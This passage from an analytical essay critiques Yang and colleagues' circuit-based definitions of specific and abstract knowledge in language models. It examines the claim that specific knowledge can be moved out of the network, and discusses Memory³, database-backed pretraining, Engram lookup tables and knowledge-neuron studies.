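The last case is a circuit, such as an attention head, that always copies the previous token, so that "bye" leads to "bye" and "ha" leads to "ha". Yang and colleagues use it to show that Definition 4 is stricter than the last condition of Definition 3. That condition requires the input-output pairs to share a meaning, and they do, because $\mathbf t_{\text{out}}(S)=\mathbf t_{\text{in}}(S)$ every time. Definition 4 applies this requirement to the inputs and the outputs separately. The inputs "bye", "ha" and "very" have nothing in common, and neither do the outputs, so the circuit counts as knowledge but isn't specific.

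Since abstract knowledge is whatever fails the test for specific knowledge, it can also include circuits that few people would call abstract. Suppose a neuron raises the score of a comma after many unrelated phrases. Its output is always the same, but its inputs share no meaning, so it counts as abstract unless a judge accepts "places where a comma fits" as a shared meaning.

### How small is a small fraction?

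The allowance for small differences makes sense for long outputs, since two twenty-token sentences that differ in one token differ by 5%. But many circuits affect only one token, and two single tokens are either identical or completely different. A neuron that sometimes produces "Beijing" and sometimes "Peking" would then be abstract. Perhaps Yang and colleagues mean that the output may differ in a small fraction of texts. The neuron would then be specific if it produced "Peking" rarely enough.

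Neither reading deals well with circuits that have two possible outputs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) examines models of Python code in which most parameters are zero, which makes circuits easier to read. A Python string must end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double, and one circuit copies the kind of opening mark forward to predict the closing one. For grammar, *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) tests whether models continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and "The key on the cabinet" with "is". The rule covers an unlimited number of sentences but has only two outputs in this test.

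A circuit for either task is abstract under Definition 4. But if we divide the agreement circuit into one class for "are" and another for "is", each class has a fixed output and inputs with a shared meaning (plural subjects or singular ones), so both classes are specific, although the model's computation has not changed.

### Copying only "Beijing"

The same division works on the induction head. Yang and colleagues don't discuss this case, but we can reason it through from their definitions. Let $\mathcal K$ be the induction-head class, and keep only the subgraphs in which the copied token is "Beijing":

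$$\mathcal K_{\text{Beijing}}=\{S\in\mathcal K:\ \mathbf t_{\text{out}}(S)=\text{"Beijing"}\}$$

One member could come from the text "she visited Beijing in May and he visited Beijing in June". The smaller class meets all four conditions of Definition 3, because ordinary texts contain its subgraphs with positive probability, the subgraphs still match one another, their weights haven't changed, and the pairs still share a meaning. The output is now always "Beijing", and the inputs all have the form "[a] Beijing … [a]". So $\mathcal K_{\text{Beijing}}$ seems to be specific knowledge.

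With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, we can split one abstract piece of knowledge into as many as 50,000 specific ones. Together they contain the same subgraphs as the original class, so the completeness assumption still holds after the split if it held before. We can split multiplication in the same way. For example, the texts in which a model correctly works out an answer of 56088 form one specific piece, because their output is fixed and their inputs share the meaning "expressions equal to 56088". Whether a model has a lot of abstract knowledge or almost none could therefore depend on how we choose to divide it. This matters because Yang and colleagues go on to argue that all specific knowledge can be moved out of the network.

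Dividing knowledge by output also ignores similarities in how the model computes. Kisako and colleagues compared the circuit that calculates "2 * 1 + 3" and answers "5" with the circuit that calculates the same expression in words and answers "five". These two circuits overlapped more than most pairs in the study, even though their outputs shared no tokens. The circuits for calculating an expression and for writing it out in words were less alike, even though the input was the same.

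### Would the largest possible class settle it?

Definition 3 already seemed to need a rule that each class be as large as possible while keeping a shared meaning. That rule would also exclude $\mathcal K_{\text{Beijing}}$, which lies inside the full induction-head class. The induction head would then be a single abstract piece of knowledge again, as Yang and colleagues intended.

In practice, it is hard to tell when a class has become too large. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit on an equal mixture of addition problems and questions about which object was in which box. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the mixed circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as circuits found on each task alone. Yet the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes and the box circuit only 0.12 on addition, which suggests a separate mechanism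 for each task. Yang and colleagues' matching rule should separate such mechanisms, but a standard search averages scores over all the texts without checking whether the subgraphs match.

The size of the largest class also depends on which parts have to match. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani measured how much of the circuit for one input was made up of parts that mattered on at least half of the inputs for the same task. The median was 88.6% for attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but 3.9% for individual neurons. The shared heads and blocks were hardly particular to their task, since removing those shared by another task's inputs did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Matching whole blocks would therefore tend to produce broad classes with varied outputs, while matching individual neurons, as Yang and colleagues do, would tend to produce narrow ones.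 The choice of unit alone may determine whether many pieces of knowledge are labelled specific or abstract.

A closely related puzzle in philosophy, the generality problem, affects reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* gives the example of Smith, who looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe there is a maple tree nearby. The process that produced his belief could be described as perception, vision, or visual experience of a maple tree on a sunny afternoon, and these may differ in reliability.

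James Beebe proposed using the broadest class of processes that cannot be divided into parts with different chances of producing a true belief. Kampa's *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem* recounts Julian Dutant and Erik Olsson's objection that we can always separate the cases that produced true beliefs from those that produced false ones. The first group is perfectly reliable, so Beebe's rule makes every true belief perfectly justified. A version for circuits would choose the broadest class that cannot be divided into parts with different chances of each output. Separating the "Beijing" texts from the rest changes those chances, so the rule would split the induction head into single-output classes, which we wanted to avoid.

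Lyons offers a more promising rule in *Algorithm and Parameters*. He identifies a process by its complete algorithm and the values of any variables that affect how it runs, such as the lighting in the case of vision. The induction head copies the token "Beijing", but the token needn't change how the copying works, which is a reason to keep all the copied tokens in one class. Applying the rule to a network would require a way to distinguish the material a circuit works on from the conditions that change how it works, and Yang and colleagues' definitions don't provide one.

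We could also ask people what a circuit does. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues found that people almost always name things at a middle level, such as "dog" instead of "animal" or "labrador". In one study, at least 530 of 540 responses used the same middle-level word for an object. People would presumably describe the induction head as copying, not as copying "Beijing". But many circuits may do things that have no everyday name.

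### Facts recalled through shared heads

The largest-class rule can awkwardly classify the circuits behind a simple fact as abstract. On the route to "Beijing" that uses only attention heads, the head that responds to "capital" produces "Beijing" in one text and "Paris" in another, so its circuit is abstract. The circuit of the head that responds to "China" is also abstract, because its output can be "panda".

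Treating the two heads as one circuit doesn't necessarily help. If the "China" head also responds to "France", the same pair of heads can produce "Paris", so the largest class covers several countries. A model could then complete "The capital of China is" correctly every time without any specific knowledge of China's capital. Restricting the class to China makes the fact specific again, but if we can narrow classes this way, copying "Beijing" also becomes specific. One could accept that a fact recalled by a general mechanism is abstract knowledge. The label would then describe how a model stores a fact, and the same fact could be specific in one model and abstract in another even if both give identical answers.

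Recalling a single fact may also use both specific and abstract knowledge. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes an account from earlier research in which early MLP layers add information to the vector at "France", and later attention heads extract the capital from it. Some of the MLP neurons might be used only for France, while the heads are used for many countries.

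Even the Beijing neuron depends on general-purpose heads outside its circuit. The completeness assumption allows this, because the computation on one text can be a union of several circuits. The specific piece of knowledge is therefore only part of the fact. On this account, a model with the neuron but without the heads would fail to answer.

### A prime test with one answer

A circuit can have a fixed output without any cutting. Suppose a model answers "no" by default when asked whether a number is prime, and a separate circuit raises "yes" when the number passes a test. The inputs that produce "yes" have a clear shared meaning, since they are all primes, and the output never varies. This procedure is therefore specific knowledge under Definition 4, like the Beijing neuron. It remains specific under the largest-class rule because the circuit has no other output. If different primes used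 different neurons, the matching rule would divide them into several classes, each still with one output.

Testing whether a number is prime can take a lot of work. Confirming by trial division that 9,973 is prime, for example, requires checking that none of the 25 primes below 100 divides it. Language models may not test primes this way, but the argument applies to any circuit that detects something hard to compute and responds with a fixed token. Chess notation is a more realistic example. Players write "#" after a move that gives checkmate, so a model that predicts this symbol by working out that the king has no escape would be doing a complicated computation with one possible output.

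Yang and colleagues could exclude such circuits with a stricter requirement on the inputs. They describe the Beijing neuron's inputs as "fixed tokens with variable positions". If all specific knowledge had to fit that description, the prime test would be abstract because the numbers vary, and $\mathcal K_{\text{Beijing}}$ would be abstract because [a] varies. But a neuron that responded to "China" and "capital" in both English and French would also become abstract, which seems wrong for a single fact. And without the largest-class rule, a circuit could meet the stricter requirement if each combination of [a] and [b] were treated as a separate class, with fixed inputs and a fixed output. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion such combinations.

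### Does abstract knowledge need more complex circuits?

Based on Definition 4, Yang and colleagues expect abstract knowledge to have more complex circuits than specific knowledge, because its inputs and outputs vary more and so express more complex patterns. They associate abstract knowledge with algorithms and specific knowledge with trivia. This reasoning influenced the design of the Memory³ model. They assumed that a network's capacity for abstract knowledge depends on how many layers and heads it has, and gave the model 44 blocks with 40 heads each, within a budget of 2.4 billion parameters.

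The claim doesn't follow from the definition. $\mathcal K_{\text{Beijing}}$ is specific, if we allow it as a class, and the full induction-head class is abstract, but both consist of the same kind of two-edge subgraph. The Beijing neuron and the head that repeats the last word each use one edge, but only the neuron's circuit is specific. The prime test is also specific, and it could be far more complex than any of these.

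The argument from variability fails for copying, because an attention head can use the same weights to copy "tiger", "Beijing" or any other token. More possible outputs do require more components when each output has to be handled separately, as in a list of capitals, but Yang and colleagues would treat each entry in that list as specific knowledge. A fixed output makes only the production of the answer simpler. The model still has to detect when to produce it, which can be arbitrarily hard.

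Measurements on real models show how much abstract skills can vary in complexity. *Skill Path* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced three skills with varied outputs in GPT-2 Small. Apart from two components in the last layer, the main components for taking in information from the previous token were in the first three of the model's 12 layers, and those for induction were in the first seven. In-context learning, which means picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt, used nearly all the layers. The previous-token skill involved 325 paths through the network, induction 466, and in-context learning between 537 and 622. The induction count also suggests that the two-edge circuit in the definitions is an idealisation, although the counts aren't directly comparable because *Skill Path* used a different graph.

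Recalling a fact can also depend on several steps, even though the answer is fixed, and a model can have more than one way to reach that answer. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) looked for minimal sets of layers that were enough to recall a given fact in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. These sets often skipped layers, and removing any layer from a set damaged recall. Most of the facts had at least one alternative set that also worked.

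Yang and colleagues don't define complexity, and different measures of it can give different results. Even the number of edges depends on how closely the circuit must reproduce the model's behaviour. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared a standard model with an adversarially trained one on sentences of the "Mary and John" type. At 85% faithfulness, the two circuits needed equal numbers of edges. At 90%, the standard model's circuit needed 4,000 edges and the other 1,000. At 95%, they needed 16,000 and 2,000.

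The link between abstraction and complexity is therefore an added hypothesis. Yang and colleagues say only that they expect it, and it could still be true as a tendency, so a few counterexamples don't refute it. Testing it would take a large sample of circuits, a fixed rule for classifying them, and a single measure of complexity. The sample would also have to go beyond famous examples, because small, tidy circuits are the easiest to describe.

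## Can specific knowledge be moved out of the network?

Yang and colleagues argue that a model can do without any given piece of specific knowledge, as long as it can read a suitable text when needed. If they are right, a developer could train a smaller network and keep many facts in a cheaper store. The argument rests on two more definitions and an informal proof.

### Separable and imitable knowledge

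Definition 6 concerns a piece of knowledge $\mathcal K$ in a reference model. The piece is separable if there is another model $M$ that meets two conditions:

- On every realization of $\mathcal K$, $M$ gives at least one token of the associated output a low probability, such as $\mathbb P_M(t_i\mid t_0\dots t_{i-1})\le 1/2$.
- There is one text $\mathbf t_*$ that fixes this. With $\mathbf t_*$ in front of the input, $M$ gives every token of the associated output a high probability, such as $\mathbb P_M(t_i\mid \mathbf t_*\,t_0\dots t_{i-1})\ge 0.9$, again on every realization.

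If the same input can have several correct continuations, Yang and colleagues add up their probabilities. They offer 1/2 and 0.9 only as examples.

For the capital of China, $\mathbf t_*$ could be "The capital of China is Beijing". Under Definition 7, a separable piece of knowledge is also imitable if any of its realizations can serve as $\mathbf t_*$, so that one example of the knowledge in use is enough to restore it. Separability also allows $\mathbf t_*$ to be other kinds of text, such as written instructions for long multiplication. Yang and colleagues don't know whether any knowledge is separable but not imitable.

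In the definition, "every realization" has to exclude texts that give the answer away. Take the text "Beijing, China's capital, is cold in January. The capital of China is Beijing." This text is a realization if the Beijing neuron contributes to the last word. But a model that knows nothing about China could get the last word from the first sentence, so it would fail the first condition.

### The proof that specific knowledge is imitable

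Claim 1 states that every piece of specific knowledge is imitable, and therefore separable. The informal proof considers a reference text followed by a new text, in the form "[a][b] … [a′][b′]". Here [a] and [a′] are inputs of the circuit, and [b] and [b′] are outputs. Because the knowledge is specific, [a] and [a′] share a meaning, and [b] and [b′] are nearly the same. The model then needs a circuit with three parts:

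1. One part detects the shared meaning, such as "China" together with "capital".
2. An induction head marks [b] with the meaning of the words before it. When the same meaning turns up at [a′], the head attends to [b].
3. The last part copies [b], with slight changes if necessary, to produce [b′].

This reading circuit is abstract, because it works for any answer. If the reference gave Nanjing as the capital, the circuit would output "Nanjing". A model could therefore lose $\mathcal K$ and keep the circuit. To obtain such a model, Yang and colleagues suggest training the reference model on texts in which the usual output never follows the input, while everything else stays the same. The result, combined with the reading circuit, is the required $M$. (The proof also assumes that the input comes before the output. Otherwise one has to split the circuit in two, and they only sketch how.)

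The construction has three features that later shaped the Memory³ model. Only one attention head attends from the new text to the reference, that head needs very few of the reference's tokens, and the reference's tokens need not attend to anything outside the reference.

### Is the claim too easy to satisfy?

Definition 6 requires only that some $M$ exists, not that $M$ keeps the reference model's other abilities or gets the missing knowledge from the text. Suppose we train a copy of the reference model to fail at multiplication unless the text begins with a worked multiplication. Multiplication then counts as imitable, even though the whole procedure is still in the network. A useful definition would have to distinguish text that supplies knowledge from text that only triggers knowledge the network already has.

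The proof also assumes that a model can forget one fact without side effects. Training on texts in which "Beijing" never follows "the capital of China is" might instead teach the model to avoid "Beijing" there even when a reference has just stated the answer, and the second condition would then fail.

Even with clean forgetting, the reference already contains the answer. For simple facts, Claim 1 is therefore close to the observation that a model that can read can take an answer from a page in front of it. The claim is stranger for a circuit like the prime test, which is specific because its output is always "yes". The reference would be something like "Is 9,973 prime? Yes", and the first part of the reading circuit would still have to detect what the inputs have in common, which is that they are prime. All the difficult work would stay in the network, and the reference would supply only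 the word "yes". The definitions also wouldn't reveal a model that skipped this work, because they test $M$ only on realizations, where the answer is always "yes". A model that also called 7,917 prime (it is 3 × 2,639) would pass.

Claim 1 also covers only one piece at a time, with a different $M$ for each, but the engineering plan needs a single model that lacks many pieces at once. If we divide copying into 50,000 specific pieces, one for each token, a model might lose any one of them and still read references well enough, but a model that lost all of them couldn't copy anything from a reference.

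Definition 6 is in deeper tension with the rest of the theory. Yang and colleagues included the circuit in their definition of knowledge because calculating a product and looking it up are different kinds of knowledge. Definition 6 drops this requirement and judges $M$ by its output probabilities alone, which makes this part of the theory behavioural. A model that copies "Beijing" from a reference uses a different circuit from one with a Beijing neuron, so by their own definition it has a different piece of knowledge. "Moving" the fact therefore means replacing one mechanism with another that gives the same answers, which is all an engineer needs.

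The converse of Claim 1 would be that only specific knowledge is imitable. Yang and colleagues leave this open because a model might also pick up some abstract knowledge from examples. One example could be enough to restore a house style for writing dates, say, even though the output changes with every date. Copying, however, seems impossible to restore this way. A model that can't copy gains nothing from the example "lamp tiger and lamp tiger", since it would have to copy to use it. The definitions don't determine where the boundary lies, because the method with the retrained multiplier would make almost anything imitable.

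### What does it cost to store a passage?

Definition 8 describes a model with several kinds of memory. At each step the model uses the text so far, the non-separable knowledge in its own network, and encoded realizations of separable knowledge. Each memory format has its own way of encoding a realization, called its write function. Yang and colleagues compare three formats:

- Model parameters, which training writes.
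- Plain text, which needs no writing but which the model must process in full each time.
- Explicit memory, their own format, which consists of some of the internal vectors that the attention layers compute from a reference. The model computes them once and saves them to disk.

*The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, uses "explicit memory" more broadly, to include plain text.

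The cost of storing a piece of knowledge is the write cost plus the number of uses times the read cost, and the best format is the one with the lowest total. Yang and colleagues worked this out for their 2.4-billion-parameter model and a reference of 128 tokens. The unit is a trillion arithmetic operations:

| Format | Write | Each use | Total for 100 uses | Total for 20,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
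| Parameters | 2.24 | 0 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Explicit memory | 0.308 | 0.000144 | 0.322 | 3.19 |
| Plain text | 0 | 0.624 | 62.4 | 12,480 |

Explicit memory takes less compute than plain text when a piece of knowledge is used more than $0.308/(0.624-0.000144)\approx0.494$ times, and less than parameters up to $(2.24-0.308)/0.000144\approx13{,}400$ uses. (The threshold can be a fraction because the formula uses the expected number of uses.) Common expressions should therefore go into the parameters, the rarest trivia should remain as text, and everything in between should go into explicit memory.

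The true range is probably wider, because the figures for parameters and plain text are lower bounds. For parameters, Yang and colleagues assumed that reading takes no compute and that a single training step stores a fact. Earlier research suggests that a model may learn a fact poorly if it sees that fact fewer than a few hundred times. With 100 training steps, the write cost would be 224 and the upper limit would be about 1.55 million uses.

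However, the calculation has two weaknesses. First, the formula adds up the operations needed for each piece of knowledge, but the calculation treats a 128-token passage as one piece. An encyclopedia passage of that length may contain a dozen facts, and the result doesn't depend on which circuits they involve. Second, the calculation counts operations rather than time. Reading explicit memories took about 0.2% of the model's operations, yet the model produced 733 tokens per second with memory and 1,131 without. Yang and colleagues attribute the slowdown mainly to loading memories from disk and to unoptimised code.

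### The Memory³ model

Yang and colleagues trained the model from scratch and gave it a store of 110 million references. After every 64 tokens, a similarity search picks five references, and the attention layers read the explicit memories of those references alongside the current text. The design follows the proof. The model encodes each reference in isolation, and each attention head keeps only 8 of its 128 tokens. This selection, along with further compression, cut the store from about 7,340 terabytes to 4.

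They then tested the finished model with its memory on and off:

| Test | With memory | Without | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 80.51 | 73.14 | 7.37 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 59.29 | 56.32 | 2.97 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | 58.24 | 55.72 | 2.52 |
| MMLU (English exams) | 59.68 | 57.29 | 2.39 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 52.84 | 51.33 | 1.51 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 58.11 | 57.42 | 0.69 |
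| Winogrande (resolving pronouns) | 74.51 | 74.35 | 0.16 |
| Average | 63.31 | 60.80 | 2.51 |

This was a good result for a model of its size in 2024. The average was well above the 51.78 of Llama 2 13B Chat, a model about five times as large.

The pattern of gains only partly fits the theory. Scores on mathematics and pronouns rose little, as expected if reasoning stays in the network. But school science, which draws on facts, gained less than mathematics, and HellaSwag accounts for about 40% of the total improvement. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible ending to a description of an everyday activity, which depends little on specific facts. Many of its passages come from the website WikiHow, which is also in the reference store. Yang and colleagues discarded any reference that overlapped with a question by more than two-thirds. Without this filter, the HellaSwag score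 rose to 83.37 while the other scores barely changed. Some of the remaining gain may therefore come from passages that resemble the questions but fall below the threshold.

The comparison can't show that facts had left the network, because Yang and colleagues did not identify a circuit in the model or check whether its parameters still held the information in the references. The parameters probably did, since the model first trained on 3.1 trillion tokens in the ordinary way, with no memory to rely on. A second stage with memory was supposed to cover 4 trillion tokens, but training became unstable and ended after about 120 billion.

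Yang and colleagues also proposed making the network favour abstract knowledge by using training data with fewer specific facts, smaller initial parameters, and a stronger penalty on large parameters, but they tried none of these changes in this version. Their filter for training data even selected for informative texts, which they acknowledge may have worked against this goal. The experiment is evidence that stored notes help a small model, but it does not test the theory of circuits.

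Yang and colleagues also found that explicit memory did not help a smaller model when it was present from the start of training, but did help when it was added after a period of ordinary training. They suggest that a new model is too weak to use its memories and learns to ignore them. This fits the proof, in which $M$ must already have a general ability to read before it can use a reference.

### Training a model not to memorise

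In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (ICLR 2026), Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues went further and discouraged the network from learning the facts in the first place. They used GPT-4o to mark facts in 1,000 documents, cleaned the results, and trained a smaller model on them to mark the facts in a whole Wikipedia corpus of about 3 billion tokens. Each fact has the form (entity, relation) → value, as in (Napoleon, Birth Date) → August 15, 1769. The database holds 54.6 million of these triplets.

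In the training text, a database query and its result come just before the fact. After "Napoleon was born on", the model sees the query, then the returned date, and then the date again as part of the sentence. The training objective is

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\sum_t m_t\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for the tokens of the returned value (and for the marker that ends the lookup) and 1 for all other tokens. The model gets no penalty for failing to predict the returned date, so it has little reason to memorise it. It does have to learn to write the query and to repeat the date afterwards. This is close to the mechanism in the proof of Claim 1, with a database row as the reference.

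Zhao and colleagues compared these models with standard ones of the same design, trained on the same corpus without queries. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, fell by 1.98 on average when the models wrote their own queries. For the largest pair, with 382 million parameters, it fell from 7.7 to 6.3. A version of the measure that also counts the difficulty of predicting the queries fell as well. On five tests of general language understanding, the two kinds of model performed about equally. Factual precision improved on all three tests:

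| Model | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 382 million parameters | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| With database, 382 million parameters | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |

FactScore is the percentage of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. T-REx consists of short factual completions, and PopQA consists of questions about little-known people and things.

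Zhao and colleagues then switched the database off, a test that Memory³ lacked for individual facts. FactScore dropped to 12.8 and T-REx to 38.5. On T-REx, the network alone still scored about three-quarters as high as the standard model, so much factual knowledge had stayed in its parameters. It may have learned some facts from sentences that the marking missed and guessed others from clues such as a person's name. The parameters could hold more knowledge than these scores suggest, because the model had never trained without its database.

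Forgetting worked much better. Zhao and colleagues used a standard test with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each, and removed 5% of the material by deleting rows from the database. Afterwards, a statistical test could not distinguish the model from one that had never seen the deleted material, and its other answers did not get worse. A leading method that retrains an ordinary model to forget lowered the model's general performance and made its answers about other authors worse. The proof of Claim 1 assumes clean forgetting, which happened here when the facts had been in the database all along, but not when they had to be removed from the parameters.

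The experiment supports one part of the proposal, that facts much like the Beijing example can be stored outside a network without harming its general abilities. It doesn't support defining those facts as circuits, because a language model picked them out of the text by their grammatical form, and the method would work just as well if the circuit theory were false.

### Lookup tables inside the model

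In January 2026 Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, introduced a third approach, called Engram. Most of the team worked at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Engram adds large tables to certain layers of a transformer. At each position, the model uses the last two tokens, and separately the last three, to find rows in the tables. It turns these rows into a vector $v_t$ and adds it to the residual stream:

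$$h_t\leftarrow h_t+\alpha_t v_t,\qquad 0<\alpha_t<1$$

(This leaves out a minor smoothing step.) The model computes the number $\alpha_t$, called the gate, from the rows and the current hidden vector, so that a row that doesn't fit the context has little effect.

Yang and colleagues count such n-grams as specific knowledge, so Engram stores one kind of specific knowledge in its own tables. It also reduces the waste that worried them, because the model looks up only a few rows per token, however large the tables are. But the rows are still parameters that have to be learned in training, not encoded texts, and filling them doesn't require finding a circuit.

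Cheng and colleagues compared two models that each had 26.7 billion parameters and used the same amount of computation, but one kept 5.7 billion of its parameters in tables. The model with tables scored 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, but only 1.9 points higher on TriviaQA and 0.2 points higher on PopQA, which are both sets of trivia questions. Their explanation is that the tables help piece together names such as "Diana, Princess of Wales", which early layers usually have to do. The hidden vectors at the fifth layer of the model with tables resembled those at roughly the twelfth layer of the ordinary model. This is some evidence that storing fixed patterns elsewhere leaves more of the network free for reasoning.

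They also switched the tables off in the trained model, which kept only 29–44% of its scores on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension. A division between specific and abstract knowledge could explain this gap, but so could other things. The gate opens widest at names, so without the tables the model may fail to recognise whom a question is about, even if the fact is in the network. The model had also never trained without the tables. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) shows that this kind of ablation can mislead. Closing the gate in an image generation model ruined the images, but a model trained with fixed random noise in its tables produced images almost as good as one with learned tables, scoring 2.527 against 2.426 on a measure where lower is better. Most of the benefit therefore came from having the extra pathway, not from what the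 tables contained.

For facts in language models, the contents do matter. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, studied DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a released model with Engram tables. Setting the tables to zero lowered its PopQA score by 36.8 points, more than two-thirds, and the model still gave well-formed answers but with the wrong facts. They also compressed the tables to about one bit per number, which kept the pathway but made the contents less precise. Using the compressed rows only to compute the gate did not lower the score. Using them only for the vector $v_t$ lowered it by 4.03 points. Using them for both lowered it by 6.24 points for the least popular quarter of subjects and 1.51 for the most popular. Asked who wrote *The Pianoplayers*, the model correctly answered Anthony Burgess with the original tables but answered Ellen Gilchrist with the compressed ones.

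Editing the tables alone can also change what a model answers. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, did this with a 99.5% success rate on one standard test, and the new answer carried over to 97.0% of rephrased questions. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 86.8% to 85.2%. The editing was difficult because n-grams select the rows, so different phrasings of one fact use different rows, and one row can serve many facts. Cai and colleagues therefore solved for changes to many rows at once and penalised changes to frequently used rows. A row is clearly not a piece of knowledge in the sense of Definition 4. A successful edit also doesn't show where the old fact was stored, because a new entry in the table could override a fact stored elsewhere.

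Not every model uses such a table. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, reports that training almost closed the gate, leaving its value at 0.0141 or less. The developers removed the tables before release, with almost no loss of performance. Their explanation is that the models' first layers already combined neighbouring tokens, so the tables had little to add. Whether a pattern ends up in a table therefore depends on the rest of the network as well as on the kind of knowledge.

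Reading from a table can also make a model's answers worse, and the cost formula has no term for this. *Memory Is Not Always Needed* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added lookup memory to models for biology and chemistry. On questions about laboratory protocols, the memory raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.46 to 0.53 but lowered that of a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B from 0.60 to 0.39.

### Does a stored note count as knowledge?

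Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) argue in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* that the notes an AI agent saves between sessions should not be treated as something its model has learned. The agent may keep performing better while its network stays the same, and without the notes it is no more competent than on its first day. They compare the agent to a person who has written a lesson in a diary but not absorbed it.

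They support this with a theorem about combining concepts. Suppose a field has $k$ concepts and a rule that gives an answer for every pair. A model with a fixed network looks up stored examples, and on pairs that aren't in the store its accuracy is at most $\bar\alpha$. To reach an overall accuracy of $1-\delta$, it needs at least

$$\frac{1-\delta-\bar\alpha}{1-\bar\alpha}\binom{k}{2}$$

stored examples. With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If the model gets half of the new pairs right and the target is 90%, it needs 3,960 examples, or 80% of all pairs. A suitable model that trains on the examples can learn the rule itself, and the number it needs depends on how complex the rule is, not on how many pairs there are. The theorem has an important condition, which Xu and colleagues state openly. If the fixed model can work out the rule from the examples in front of it well enough to reach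 the target, the theorem implies no disadvantage.

This is a reason to keep rules in the network, which Yang and colleagues intended to do anyway. It is a weak argument against storing the capital of China outside the network, since no rule would let a model work out that answer from other capitals. Xu and colleagues themselves cite evidence that retrieval is particularly good at supplying facts. The two sides also agree more than they appear to. Under Definition 6, a model that needs the reference does not possess the knowledge, and only the model and the store together can give the answer.

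The diary comparison does expose a gap in the definitions, because a diary helps only someone who opens it at the right page. Definitions 6 and 7 put the right text in front of the input, whereas Memory³ has to search for it among 110 million references using the last 64 tokens. The search may miss the reference if a question depends on Beijing being the capital but mentions neither China nor capitals. A network with the fact in its parameters doesn't need that search, although it still has to detect that the fact is relevant.

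## Do real models contain circuits of this kind?

Yang and colleagues took their examples from earlier experiments and did not search any model for circuits. The Beijing neuron comes from research on where models store facts.

### Four neurons for a fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for the neurons behind 27,738 facts. (The conference version followed in May 2022.) They used BERT, an older model that fills in a blank instead of continuing a text, with prompts like "The capital of Ireland is [blank]". For each neuron at the blank they calculated

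$$\text{Attr}(w)=\bar w\int_0^1\frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

where $P$ is the probability of the right answer and $\bar w$ is the neuron's normal activation. If only this neuron changes, the integral equals $P(\bar w)-P(0)$, the probability lost by switching the neuron off. That is Yang and colleagues' ablation formula without the logarithm.

Dai and colleagues kept the neurons with at least a fifth of the highest score, and then only those that recurred across most wordings of the same fact. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, but we can learn little about BERT from that number because they adjusted the second cut-off until the average fell between two and five. The effects of changing the neurons' activations are more informative. Setting the activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it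 by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen only for high activation lowered it by just 1.5%.

So some neurons matter to a particular fact across many wordings, as the Beijing example requires, but their effect is weaker than the example suggests. A 29% fall would lower a probability of 0.80 to 0.57, so the model would still answer "Dublin". The whole group of neurons would have a weight of about 0.34 in Yang and colleagues' units.

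Some neurons also contributed to more than one fact. Two facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of Ireland and France, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared 0.09. A neuron that helps produce several capitals has several outputs, so its circuit is abstract under Definition 4, although the group of neurons as a whole could still be specific.

*Knowledge Localization* (2024) found that the neurons stayed the same across wordings for some facts but changed for others. In the second group, the neurons found for a question strongly affected the answer to that question but did not correspond to the fact itself. For such a fact, the matching rule would count separate pieces of knowledge for different wordings, such as "The capital of Ireland is" and "Ireland's capital is".

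### The same method finds grammar

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar. BERT had to prefer "those" to "that" in sentences like "Carl cures those horses". They found two neurons, one for singular words and one for plural words. The search identified the plural neuron for every noun they paired with "these" or "those". Switching it off made plural words less likely and most singular words more likely. The effect extended to words outside the search, such as "two" and "several".

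It also made "scattered" less likely, although "scattered rioting" is grammatical. Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron tracks which words tend to appear with plural nouns rather than the grammatical rule. Switching off these neurons also changed at most 5.2% of BERT's word choices. For facts, they cite success rates between 1.66% and 47.86% for edits made by this method. They conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

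Most of this fits Yang and colleagues' definition. The definition doesn't separate facts from grammar, so the plural neuron counts as another piece of knowledge, an abstract one because it promotes many different words. An edge's weight only has to be non-negligible, so the edge doesn't have to decide the answer.

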